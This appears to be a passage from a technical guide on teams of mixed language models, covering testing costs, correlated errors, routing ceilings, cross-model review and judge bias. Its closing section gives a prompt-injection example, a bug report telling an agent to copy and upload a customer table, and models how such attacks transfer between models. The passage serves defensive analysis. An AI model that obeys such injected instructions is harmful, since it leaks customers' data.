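A single-model team can also fail in any of its three roles, but mixing models adds faults caused by the combination. These faults may not appear when the engineer tests either model in another team.

### Repeating the tests when models change

Test results can go out of date when a provider replaces or changes a model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was one of the nine models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which used prices from 24 September 2025. Anthropic retired the model in February 2026, about five months after that date. Claude Fable 5 got its new classifier three weeks after its release, so coding results from June 2026 may no longer hold.

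Suppose each model lasts eight months and no two retire on the same date. The table is based on a cost of 44 cents per run and the paired test in which the teams get different results on 20% of tasks, which takes about 3,500 runs.

| | Single-model team | Team of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements a year | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Roles affected each time | 3 | 1 |
| Test runs a year | 5,200 | 15,600 |
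| Cost of those runs | $2,300 | $6,900 |

Each team replaces the model in the same number of roles over the year. The mixed team spreads these replacements over three times as many stages, and each stage requires testing the whole team because a new planner can change how well the old executor works. The extra $4,600 a year equals the net gain from 9,200 bugs at 50 cents each, or nearly two months of the shop's work.

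Both teams can roughly halve the cost of testing by saving the old team's result on every task, so that only the new team has to run. They have to collect those results before the old model is retired. The mixed team can also replace two models at once if their retirement dates are close.

Optional upgrades widen the gap in testing. When a promising new model appears, a single-model team has one new version to test. A team with three different models can use the new one in any one, two or all three roles, so it has seven new versions to test.

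Providers don't always give a date for changes to their models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name or telling customers. They also found that OpenRouter could by default serve versions of a model compressed to different degrees under one name. Several agents stopped working after OpenAI removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini.

A developer can watch for such changes by running a fixed set of tasks every week. With 100 tasks and a known success rate of 80%, the test would reliably detect a drop of about 11 points and would cost $44 a week at the billing job's price. It costs no more for three models than for one, since each run uses the whole team. But if the score drops, the developer of a mixed team has three models to investigate.

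## Whether different models make different mistakes

Testing dozens of mixed teams is worthwhile only if different models tend to fail on different questions. The earlier vote among three models, each right on 80% of two-option questions, scored 89.6% because the models erred independently. All three were right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³), and exactly two were right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all erred on the same questions, the vote would score 80%, and two of the three calls would add nothing.

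Shared mistakes matter more as the team grows. If fifteen models are each 80% accurate and err independently, their majority vote would be correct 99.6% of the time. Suppose instead that every model fails on the same 10% of questions and errs independently on the rest, with each still 80% accurate overall. A vote of three models would then be correct 86.9% of the time and a vote of fifteen 90%, and adding more models couldn't raise accuracy any further.

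A majority vote can also score lower than the models in it. If three models average 80% accuracy and always fail in pairs, two of the three are wrong on 30% of the questions, and the vote scores 70%.

### How much the mistakes overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both missed. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

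Choosing models from different developers reduced the overlap only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than comparable models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy had a much larger effect. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 74% agreement on wrong answers between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The most accurate models, which a developer would most want on a team, are therefore the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

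Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. A wrong option may reflect a common misconception. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the leaderboard will count both as mistaken. Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, which is known to contain errors in its answer key.

The 60% figure also doesn't show how often two models get the same question wrong, which matters more for a vote. The earlier example of three independent models can be extended to questions with four options, with ties broken at random. If two failing models pick the same wrong option 60% of the time instead of 33%, the vote's accuracy falls only from 91.7% to 90.9%.

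*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, so the vote would have scored about 98% if their errors had been independent.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlated errors. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models probably contributed too, since two scored below 60% and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The vote scored nearly 10 points above the average model and 6 points below the best one. The comparison doesn't include a vote by only the four models that scored above 85%, which is closer to what a developer would build.

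On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively have the answers but voting can't pick them out. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

Errors in numerical estimates can also cancel when one model guesses too high and another too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models and 529 Fermi problems, which are questions about quantities that one can only estimate. Each model answered each problem about 350 times.

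Most of a model's error on a problem was the same every time. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. When the errors of N answers have a correlation of ρ, those answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty are worth 1.10 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of those are worth 1.65.

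Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best single-model team. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, switching from one to the other at around two million. Three rounds of debate shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

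### The co-failure ceiling

Routers and votes have a limit in common, because they can only return an answer that one of the models gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to bound what they can achieve. Let β be the *co-failure rate*, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. Then

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

The proof takes two lines:

1. A router or a vote returns one of the models' answers.
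2. On a share β of the questions all those answers are wrong, so whatever it returns is wrong.

A perfect router, which finds a right answer whenever there is one, reaches this ceiling. Its gain over the best single model is

maximum gain = share of questions the best model misses − β

since only questions that the best model misses and another model gets right can add anything. The limit itself is older than language models. Researchers who combined simpler classifiers already knew it, as Chen acknowledges.

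To judge whether mixing models is worthwhile, developers more often look at how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlate. Chen proves that no one can calculate β from pairwise figures alone. The proof is an example with three models, A, B and C, and four equally common kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Models that fail in pool X | Models that fail in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
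| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so the correlation between any two models' failures is zero. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model fails, is 0% in pool X and 25% in pool Y.

The same example shows that a majority vote can be inaccurate even when the ceiling is high. With two-option questions, the vote scores 25% in pool X, where the ceiling is 100%, and 75% in pool Y, where the ceiling is also 75%.

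Real models show a milder version of this problem. Chen tested 67 models from 21 model families on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A standard statistical model, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.1% of the problems. They all failed on 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many. The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as the pool grew, as one would expect if nearly every model fails on the same few problems. Chen warns that a common way of calculating the correlations inflates the gap to 32 times.

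### Measuring the possible gain in advance

The ceiling gives developers a test they can run before building a router or a voting system:

1. Collect questions that resemble the real work and have known answers, and run every candidate model on them.
2. Count the questions that the best model missed and the questions that every model missed.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for β, to allow for an unlucky sample.
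4. Subtract that limit and the best model's accuracy from 1. The result is the most that any router or vote over these answers could add.

On MATH-500, the best model scored 83.6%. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 problems, so a router or vote that chooses among their answers could score at most 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 points. With only 17 joint failures, the 95% interval for β, the share of problems that every model fails, runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. At the lower limit, the largest possible gain is 13.4 points. If a right answer is worth 5 cents, that gain is worth 0.67 cents per question, so a router or vote that adds more than this to the cost of a question can't pay for itself.

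Chen calls this a $0 test, which is true only for a developer who already has graded results. Other developers have to pay for the runs and the grading. Chen's measurements on the large pool, including a set of science questions, cost about $111. In the billing example, running four models on 330 bugs at 44 cents per run would cost about $580, much less than the $2,500 for an unpaired comparison of two teams.

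Agents can word their answers differently and still make the same mistakes, so measuring how varied the answers look is not a good substitute for grading them. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for the variety of a team's written answers, which needs no answer key. The score correlates with accuracy over all the paper's tests (0.39). But on ARC, a set of school science questions, giving the agents different personas raised the score from 1.20 to 1.35 and the accuracy of a vote by only 0.2 points. Mixing three models raised the score only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 2.5 points.

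The next table gives Chen's results for MATH-500 and two other tests.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | Questions all models missed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 17 | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 5 | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0 | 100% |

Five joint failures on the programming problems are compatible with a co-failure rate anywhere from 2.6% to 17.6%.

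The 100% ceiling on the science questions is misleading. With 52 models and four options, at least one model is almost certain to pick the right option by luck, and no router can predict which. Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had a panel of five models grade the written answers. All 18 models in this second run failed the same 10 questions, although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. The test is therefore more informative for open-ended work, such as patches, than for multiple choice.

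Models can also fail together because a question is faulty. In the Colombian test, every model missed the same five questions. One concerned a resolution whose text the prompt didn't include, and Manrique and colleagues describe another as ambiguous. A developer should read the questions that every model missed before concluding that the models share a weakness.

Part of the possible gain also comes from having more answers to choose from, rather than from variety among models. On MATH-500, the 94.8% ceiling is based on 67 answers to each problem, one from each model, while the best model's 83.6% is based on one. If that model answered each problem 67 times, at least one of its answers would be right on some of the problems it had missed. A fair estimate of what the other 66 models contribute would compare the ceiling with the best model's score when it answers 67 times and a correct answer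 is chosen whenever there is one.

### Routers that captured almost none of the gain

Chen tried four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and 480 questions from four fairly easy benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single model, at 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%.

| Router | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier based on the question's words and subject | 9% |
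| Stronger classifier that predicts whether each model will succeed | −9% |
| Classifier that picks a model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given the question and a short description of each model | 0% |

The classifier that picked a model directly lost more accuracy than a perfect router would have gained. GPT-5-mini sent every question to the best single model, so its accuracy was the same as using that model alone. Even the 9% figure is uncertain, with an interval from −67% to 50%.

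Chen's explanation is that a question's text contains little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. The routers also had few examples to learn from, because another model was right and Opus wrong on only 21 of the 480 questions, a gap of 4.4 points. A router trained on thousands of such examples might do better, as might one that chooses among specialised models. Chen didn't train a router on the 67-model results because those records don't include the prompts.

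Routing works better when the software can check an answer before deciding whether to use another model. In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers each question, and an expensive model takes over when the cheap model's answer seems unreliable. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and treated disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. GPT-5-nano alone was right 74.8% of the time, and Opus 4.8 alone 92.1%. At the same cost, the cascade scored 11.4 points higher than sending a random share of the questions to Opus. The cascade lowers the cost of reaching a given accuracy but is not more accurate than Opus alone.

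### The dispute over mixing

In 2024 Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Agents, the usual example of fusion. The models that write the first answers are the *proposers*, and the one that combines them is the *aggregator*. Wang and colleagues found that using different proposers helped. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4, a system of six open models won 59.1% of comparisons, while the best of the six won 53.1% on its own.

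In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the six proposers' answers with six answers from the best proposer, WizardLM-2, a method they named Self-MoA. The win rate rose to 65.7% with the same number of calls. Wang and colleagues had also tried a single proposer and got a worse result, but Li and colleagues think this was because Wang's team chose a weaker model.

This version of Self-MoA used two models despite its name, because the aggregator was still Qwen1.5-110B. When Li and colleagues used one model both to write four answers and to combine them, the gains over a single answer were smaller. One version of Gemma 2 went from 76.7% to 78.5%, and another from 72.4% to 75.0%.

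To compare the effects of quality and variety, Li and colleagues ran about 70 sets of proposers on each of three benchmarks. An increase of one standard deviation in the proposers' average accuracy raised the final score by 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in the variety of their answers. When a weaker model was added for its variety, the loss in quality usually outweighed the benefit.

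Li and colleagues also report an average advantage of 3.8 points for Self-MoA on general knowledge, code reasoning and maths. That figure assumes that the developer knows the best model for each subject, because Self-MoA used a general Qwen model for knowledge, a DeepSeek model for code and a Qwen maths model for maths. When Self-MoA used the DeepSeek model's answers for every subject, the best mixture beat it by 0.35 points.

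Weak members reduce the accuracy of a vote more than that of an aggregator, because a vote gives every answer the same weight. If one model scores 90%, two others score 70% and their errors are independent, the vote scores 86.8%. The two weaker models would each need to score above 75% for the vote to beat the best one. Chen calculated the vote's score for all 455 possible trios from the 15-model pool. On average, the vote scored 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro, a hard test, and 2 points below on the easier questions.

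Mixing did better when Chen chose models of more similar quality. The six models scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and Chen compared combinations of their answers with repeated answers from the best single model. With three answers on each side, the mixed team led by an average of 2.7 points, ranging from 1.0 to 5.0 over 60 random splits of the data. Errors correlated at 0.42 between two different models, compared with 0.80 between two answers from the same model. On MATH-500 the mixed team led by 2.0 points, which could be chance.

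Yang and colleagues found the largest gain from mixing models, 14.28 points, when they tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on formal logic questions. The next table gives their results for teams of eight agents, with the best of the three single-model teams in each column.

| Team of eight | Vote, same prompt | Vote, different personas | Debate, same prompt | Debate, different personas |
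|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-model team | 43.7% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 38.9% |
| Three models mixed | 47.6% | 55.6% | 49.2% | 53.2% |
| Gain from mixing | +4.0 | +3.2 | +8.7 | +14.3 |

The 14.3-point gain is so large because debate lowered the single-model teams' scores. Eight Llama agents with personas scored 52.4% by voting and 35.7% after a debate, while the mixed team fell only from 55.6% to 53.2%. Mixing models seems to have made the agents less likely to talk each other out of right answers, but a developer could also have avoided the loss by skipping the debate. The scores are consistent with a test of 126 questions. On a test of that size, the mixed team answered one more question correctly after debating than the Llama agents did by voting, and it used several times as many calls.

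When agents voted, mixing models helped little at any team size. For teams of 2 to 16 agents with personas, the mixed vote scored between 1.6 points below and 4.0 points above the best single-model vote, which is between two fewer and five more questions answered correctly. Personas helped more, adding 8 to 9 points to the votes of eight agents, and they don't require a second model.

Yang and colleagues also report that two varied agents match or beat sixteen identical ones. Their score for identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest, and the varied agents differ in persona as well as model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that two models beat sixteen calls to the best one.

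Most of the disagreement comes from how similar the models were and what the researchers compared the mix with.

| Comparison | Accuracy or win rate of the mixed models | Answers, mixed and single | Effect of mixing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 25% to 53% | 6 and 6 | −6.6 |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 58% to 91% | 15 and 1 | −6.2 |
| Chen, all trios on MMLU-Pro | Unmatched | 3 and 1 | −10 |
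| Li and colleagues, Llama and Qwen on MMLU | Both 66% | 6 and 6 | −0.5 |
| Chen, similar models on MMLU-Pro | 74% to 86.5% | 3 and 3 | +2.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, vote with personas | 37% to 52% | 8 and 8 | +3.2 |

When one model was clearly better than the rest, mixing models did worse than using that model alone, even where the mix used 3 or 15 times as many answers. When two or more models scored near the top, the effect of mixing ranged from a slight loss to a gain of about 3 points. Whether mixing appears to help can depend on which model it is compared with. In the test with Llama and Qwen, three answers from each model scored 70.7%, six from Qwen scored 69.0% and six from Llama scored 71.3%. The mix was therefore 1.7 points better than Qwen alone but 0.6 points worse than Llama alone.

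### What a correct answer costs

The cost per correct answer is the cost per question divided by the accuracy. If a call costs 1 cent and is right 80% of the time, a correct answer costs 1.25 cents. A majority vote of three such models costs 3 cents and, even with independent errors, raises accuracy only to 89.6%, so a correct answer costs 3.35 cents. Tripling the calls can't triple an accuracy of 80%, so a vote always looks bad on this measure.

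The price of each error avoided is a more useful measure. Here the vote costs 2 cents more per question and is right 9.6 percentage points more often, so avoiding one error costs about 21 cents. The vote is worth buying if an error costs more than that.

A mixed team also has higher reading costs. In the earlier example with a 50,000-token context, one call to each of three models cost 18 cents more than three calls to one model. If mixing adds 2.7 percentage points, each additional correct answer costs $6.67. At the ends of Chen's range, it would cost $3.60 or $18.

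Short questions contain little text to process, so a mixed vote costs about the same as repeated answers from one model if the models' prices are similar. The remaining extra cost is engineering. Tuning two more models costs $6,400 at the lower of the earlier estimates. If a correct answer is worth $1, a 2.7-point gain in accuracy recovers that cost after about 237,000 questions.

Switching to a better model is often a cheaper way to gain accuracy than combining several models. In the Colombian test, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 10.2 points with a single call per question, while a vote among all 15 models would have added 4.

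### Answers that no model gave

The subtitle of Chen's paper includes Mixture-of-Agents, but the proof covers only methods that return one of the models' answers. An aggregator can write an answer none of the proposers gave. In the billing example, one patch might stop the double charge after a single timeout but miss overlapping timeouts, while another handles both cases but breaks refunds. Both patches fail the tests, but a model that reads both could combine the parts that work.

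Tools can also lead to a right answer after every model has failed. An executor that runs the tests can see why its patch failed and try again. The ceiling also doesn't apply to planner and executor pairs, because they write one answer together, or to reviewers that send work back for correction.

A fused answer can also be wrong when one of the proposers was right. If r is the share of jointly failed questions that fusion rescues, and s is the share of the other questions that it spoils, then

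accuracy = (1 − β) × (1 − s) + β × r

On MATH-500, where β is 5.2%, rescuing half of the joint failures would add 2.6 points to the ceiling, but spoiling 3% of the other questions would take away 2.8 points. On the written science questions, where all the models failed 12.7% of the time, rescuing half would add 6.3 points. The overall scores in the Mixture-of-Agents comparisons combine these two effects, so a developer who tests fusion should save every proposer's answer and count the rescued and spoiled questions separately.

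## Review by a different model and resistance to attack

The co-failure ceiling doesn't apply to a reviewer, and a reviewer's task is also easier than a voter's. In the billing example, a voter has to find the fault and write a patch, while a reviewer only has to notice that an existing patch ignores overlapping timeouts.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open-weight models check one another's answers on nine benchmarks. Checking brought larger gains on maths and logic puzzles than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku takes far less time than solving one, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. A code patch is closer to the Sudoku, especially if the reviewer can run the tests.

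### What a review costs

In the earlier estimate, a verifier's input costs 1 cent. If it writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, at $10 per million, the review costs 2 cents. Also reviewing the plan and the tests, at similar length, brings the total to 6 cents. Having a second model do the whole job, as a voter does, would cost about 44 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The larger expense comes after the review, if the reviewer objects and the executor has to read the criticism and keep working. Five more calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about 11 cents, because each one rereads a history of at least 60,000 tokens. A false alarm can therefore cost over five times as much as the review itself.

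If the reviewer objects to 40% of patches, a single review adds an average of 6.5 cents to the cost of each bug. If a working patch is worth $20, one extra success in about 300 bugs covers that cost. One extra success in a hundred would also repay $3,200 of tuning after about 24,000 bugs, or five months of the shop's work. The running cost therefore matters much less than whether the review improves the work or damages it.

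### GitHub's Rubber Duck

Rubber Duck is a reviewer built into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It always uses a different model from the one doing the work. At launch, GPT-5.4 reviewed Claude's work. In May 2026 GitHub added Claude as a reviewer for GPT sessions and made GPT-5.5 available as a reviewer for Claude.

According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent asks for a review after planning a large change, partway through complex code, after writing tests, or when it keeps failing. It usually skips the review for small changes. The reviewer can read the code but can't edit it. It marks each problem as blocking, non-blocking or a suggestion, and the main agent decides what to do. In one project, the reviewer noticed that a proposed scheduler would start and then exit without running any jobs.

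GitHub tested the feature on SWE-bench Pro, a set of large coding problems from open-source projects. With GPT-5.4 as reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involve three or more files and would normally take more than 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

GitHub's announcement gives no absolute scores, so the size of the gain is unclear. Closing 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Opus would add 1.5 points if Opus was 2 points ahead, and 7.5 if it was 10 points ahead. The other figures suggest a small gap. GitHub found that reviews help more on difficult problems, so the average gain should be below 3.8 points, which would put Opus no more than about 5 points ahead.

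The announcement also gives no cost figures, so a customer can't tell whether Sonnet with a reviewer costs less than Opus alone. GitHub acknowledges that each review adds waiting time and model usage, but argues that catching errors early can save both.

GitHub also did not report a test with a Claude model as the reviewer, so the gain could come from any second review, from GPT-5.4's skill, or from its being a different model. Opus would be a particularly useful control because it is stronger than Sonnet but from the same family.

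### When each model reviews both itself and the other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of control with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They tried every pairing of writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and had to return a complete program.

A review changes the success rate by

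(1 − p) × f − p × b

where p is the share of drafts that are right, f is the share of wrong drafts the review fixes, and b is the share of right drafts it breaks.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Final success rate | Cost per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | | | 91.4% | $0.226 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | $0.389 | 136 s |
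| Claude | GPT | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% | $0.382 | 118 s |
| GPT | None | | | 71.6% | $0.190 | 39 s |
| GPT | GPT | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% | $0.312 | 68 s |
| GPT | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% | $0.443 | 112 s |

GPT's review of its own drafts added 12.9 points, and Claude's review of them added 18.1, so about 70% of the improvement didn't need a second model. The remaining difference of six problems out of 116 may be due to chance or to Claude's greater skill at these problems. Each of those six problems cost about $2.50 in extra fees, compared with 95 cents for each net success from GPT's own review.

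Claude alone did better than either pair that started from a GPT draft, and it cost half as much as GPT with Claude reviewing. A developer who can draft with Claude therefore has no reason to pay for the review.

GPT's reviews lowered the accuracy of Claude's drafts. When 91.4% of drafts are correct, a reviewer that fixes 30% of the wrong ones raises accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points, and breaking 2.8% of the correct ones cancels that gain. GPT broke 12% of the correct drafts. In one case, it replaced a working calculation with a new design that failed the hidden tests.

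The prompt may have encouraged such rewrites by requiring the reviewer to produce a program every time. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer to decide whether the draft needs changing. Rubber Duck's reviewer only comments, so the main agent can ignore bad advice. If the harness can run tests, it can also keep the original whenever a revision fails a test that the original passed.

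### AgentCARD's plan verifier

Jiang and colleagues added a verifier to their teams on MCP-Atlas. The verifier reads the task, the list of tools and the plan before the executor starts. It is instructed to approve the plan unless it finds a specific defect. If it finds one, the planner revises the plan, up to twice.

| Planner | Verifier | Executor | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
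| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.3% | $0.050 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 |

The three-model team's success rate was 15 points higher than the all-GPT team's, at less than a third of the price. Most of that difference came from replacing GPT with MiniMax as the executor, which raised the success rate from 68.7% to 80.4%. Having GLM write the plans instead of GPT added the other 3.4 points. Compared with using MiniMax in every role, the three-model team had a success rate 11.4 points higher and cost one cent more per task, or about 9 cents per additional success.

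Using a different model as the verifier doesn't always improve results. When MiniMax carried out GLM's plans, having GPT check them raised its success rate from 69.9% to 83.8% of tasks. When it carried out GPT's plans, having GLM check them lowered the rate from 80.4% to 75.3%. GPT was the better planner here, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it is a better planner than the model it checks.

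Skill may not fully explain the gain. If GPT had simply replaced GLM's ideas with its own, the score would probably have been near 80.4%. The extra 3.4 points could come from combining two models' ideas, or from chance, which the study's published margins probably understate. GLM also gained 4.6 points by checking its own plans, so some of the benefit comes from having any model check them. Testing a stronger verifier from GLM's own family would help separate these effects, but Jiang and colleagues didn't do this.

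They also tried a verifier on FinanceBench. When Qwen3.5-27B checked the plans MiniMax wrote for a GLM executor, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 62.7%. They describe this as a 9.4-point lead over the strongest two-role team, but the two-role Qwen team described earlier scored 60.0%. The team with the verifier led that team by only 2.7 points and cost five or six cents per task, compared with less than one cent.

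### Which errors a second reviewer finds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured only whether reviewers found errors, not whether the errors were then fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 64, or 42.7%.

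The mixed pair and the two Claude sessions made the same number of calls, and the difference in errors found is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5.4's review alone found 64 errors, as many as both Claude sessions combined. On the 29 pieces where every call succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a gap that may be due to chance. Most of the gain could therefore come from choosing a better reviewer.

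Claude and GPT found 35 of the same errors, which is also more overlap than one would expect from independent reviewers. If their findings had been independent, the pair would have found about 64% of the errors.

Claude scored higher as a reviewer of code and GPT-5.4 as a reviewer of tutorials, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap reviewer from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so choosing a cheaper reviewer can remove the benefit of using a different model.

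A different model also raises its own false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature Claude had used didn't exist. A reviewer with older training data may often make this mistake, and the model that wrote the code may remove working code if it accepts the claim.

These results need confirmation. The program that counted errors compared the reviews with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. That would exaggerate the mixed pair's lead. Song also couldn't check the Claude records against the model's original output.

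### Judges that favour similar models

A reviewer may be too lenient towards work that resembles its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

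In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This method marks a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake, and a correct answer as wrong whenever the judge got the question wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, a bias that doesn't require any preference for a familiar style. A weak verifier can reject a strong author's good work in the same way, even if the two come from different developers.

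Lu and colleagues measured how much this affects the value of checking. They define a checker's gain as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60% of answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them, the gain falls to 9 points.

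In these tests, models gained most by checking answers from other families and least by checking their own. Differences in skill may again explain part of this, because models from other families are on average weaker than a strong checker and make more errors for it to catch. Some models may also have checked their work before answering, which would leave fewer errors for a second check by the same model. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such earlier checking may also be why Claude gained nothing by reviewing its own programs.

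To measure favouritism, researchers have to separate it from quality, because a judge may rate its own family highly when that family's answers are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how judges from four open-weight families rated the same family's answers. Each judge gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave that family. Simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

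The order of the answers affected the judges' choices more than model family did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. A verifier that chooses between two patches should therefore compare them twice, once in each order. This raises the cost of a 2-cent review to 4 cents but doesn't require another model.

Evidence on commercial models is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how language models work. On one of the paper's two measures, each judge scored its own family 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, but the ranking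 was the same under both judges.

If Claude and GPT each write a patch for a billing bug and one of them chooses between the patches, it is judging its own work. A third model would avoid that but would need its own tuning. Choosing the patch that passes more tests is cheaper, and a judge is then needed only when both patches pass the same number.

### Malicious input

Mixing models may also make a team harder to attack. An agent that reads text from strangers can mistake part of it for instructions, and attackers exploit this with *prompt injection*. For example, someone could send the web shop a bug report with instructions to copy the customer table into the agent's test files and upload them. If the planner's model follows these instructions, a verifier on a different model might still refuse.

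Attacks often transfer between models. Developers train all of them to follow written instructions, so a message that fools one has a fair chance of fooling another. An attacker can also test a message on several public models before sending it.

The benefit of mixing models depends on how many agents an attacker has to fool. In the table, a malicious report has a 10% chance of fooling any given model. If all the agents run on the same model, the report fools either all of them or none. In the last column, half of the reports that fool a given model also fool all the others, and the rest fool each model independently. The percentages are illustrative, not measured.

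| Agents the attacker must fool | One model | Different models, independent | Different models, half transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 10% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| At least two of three voters | 10% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
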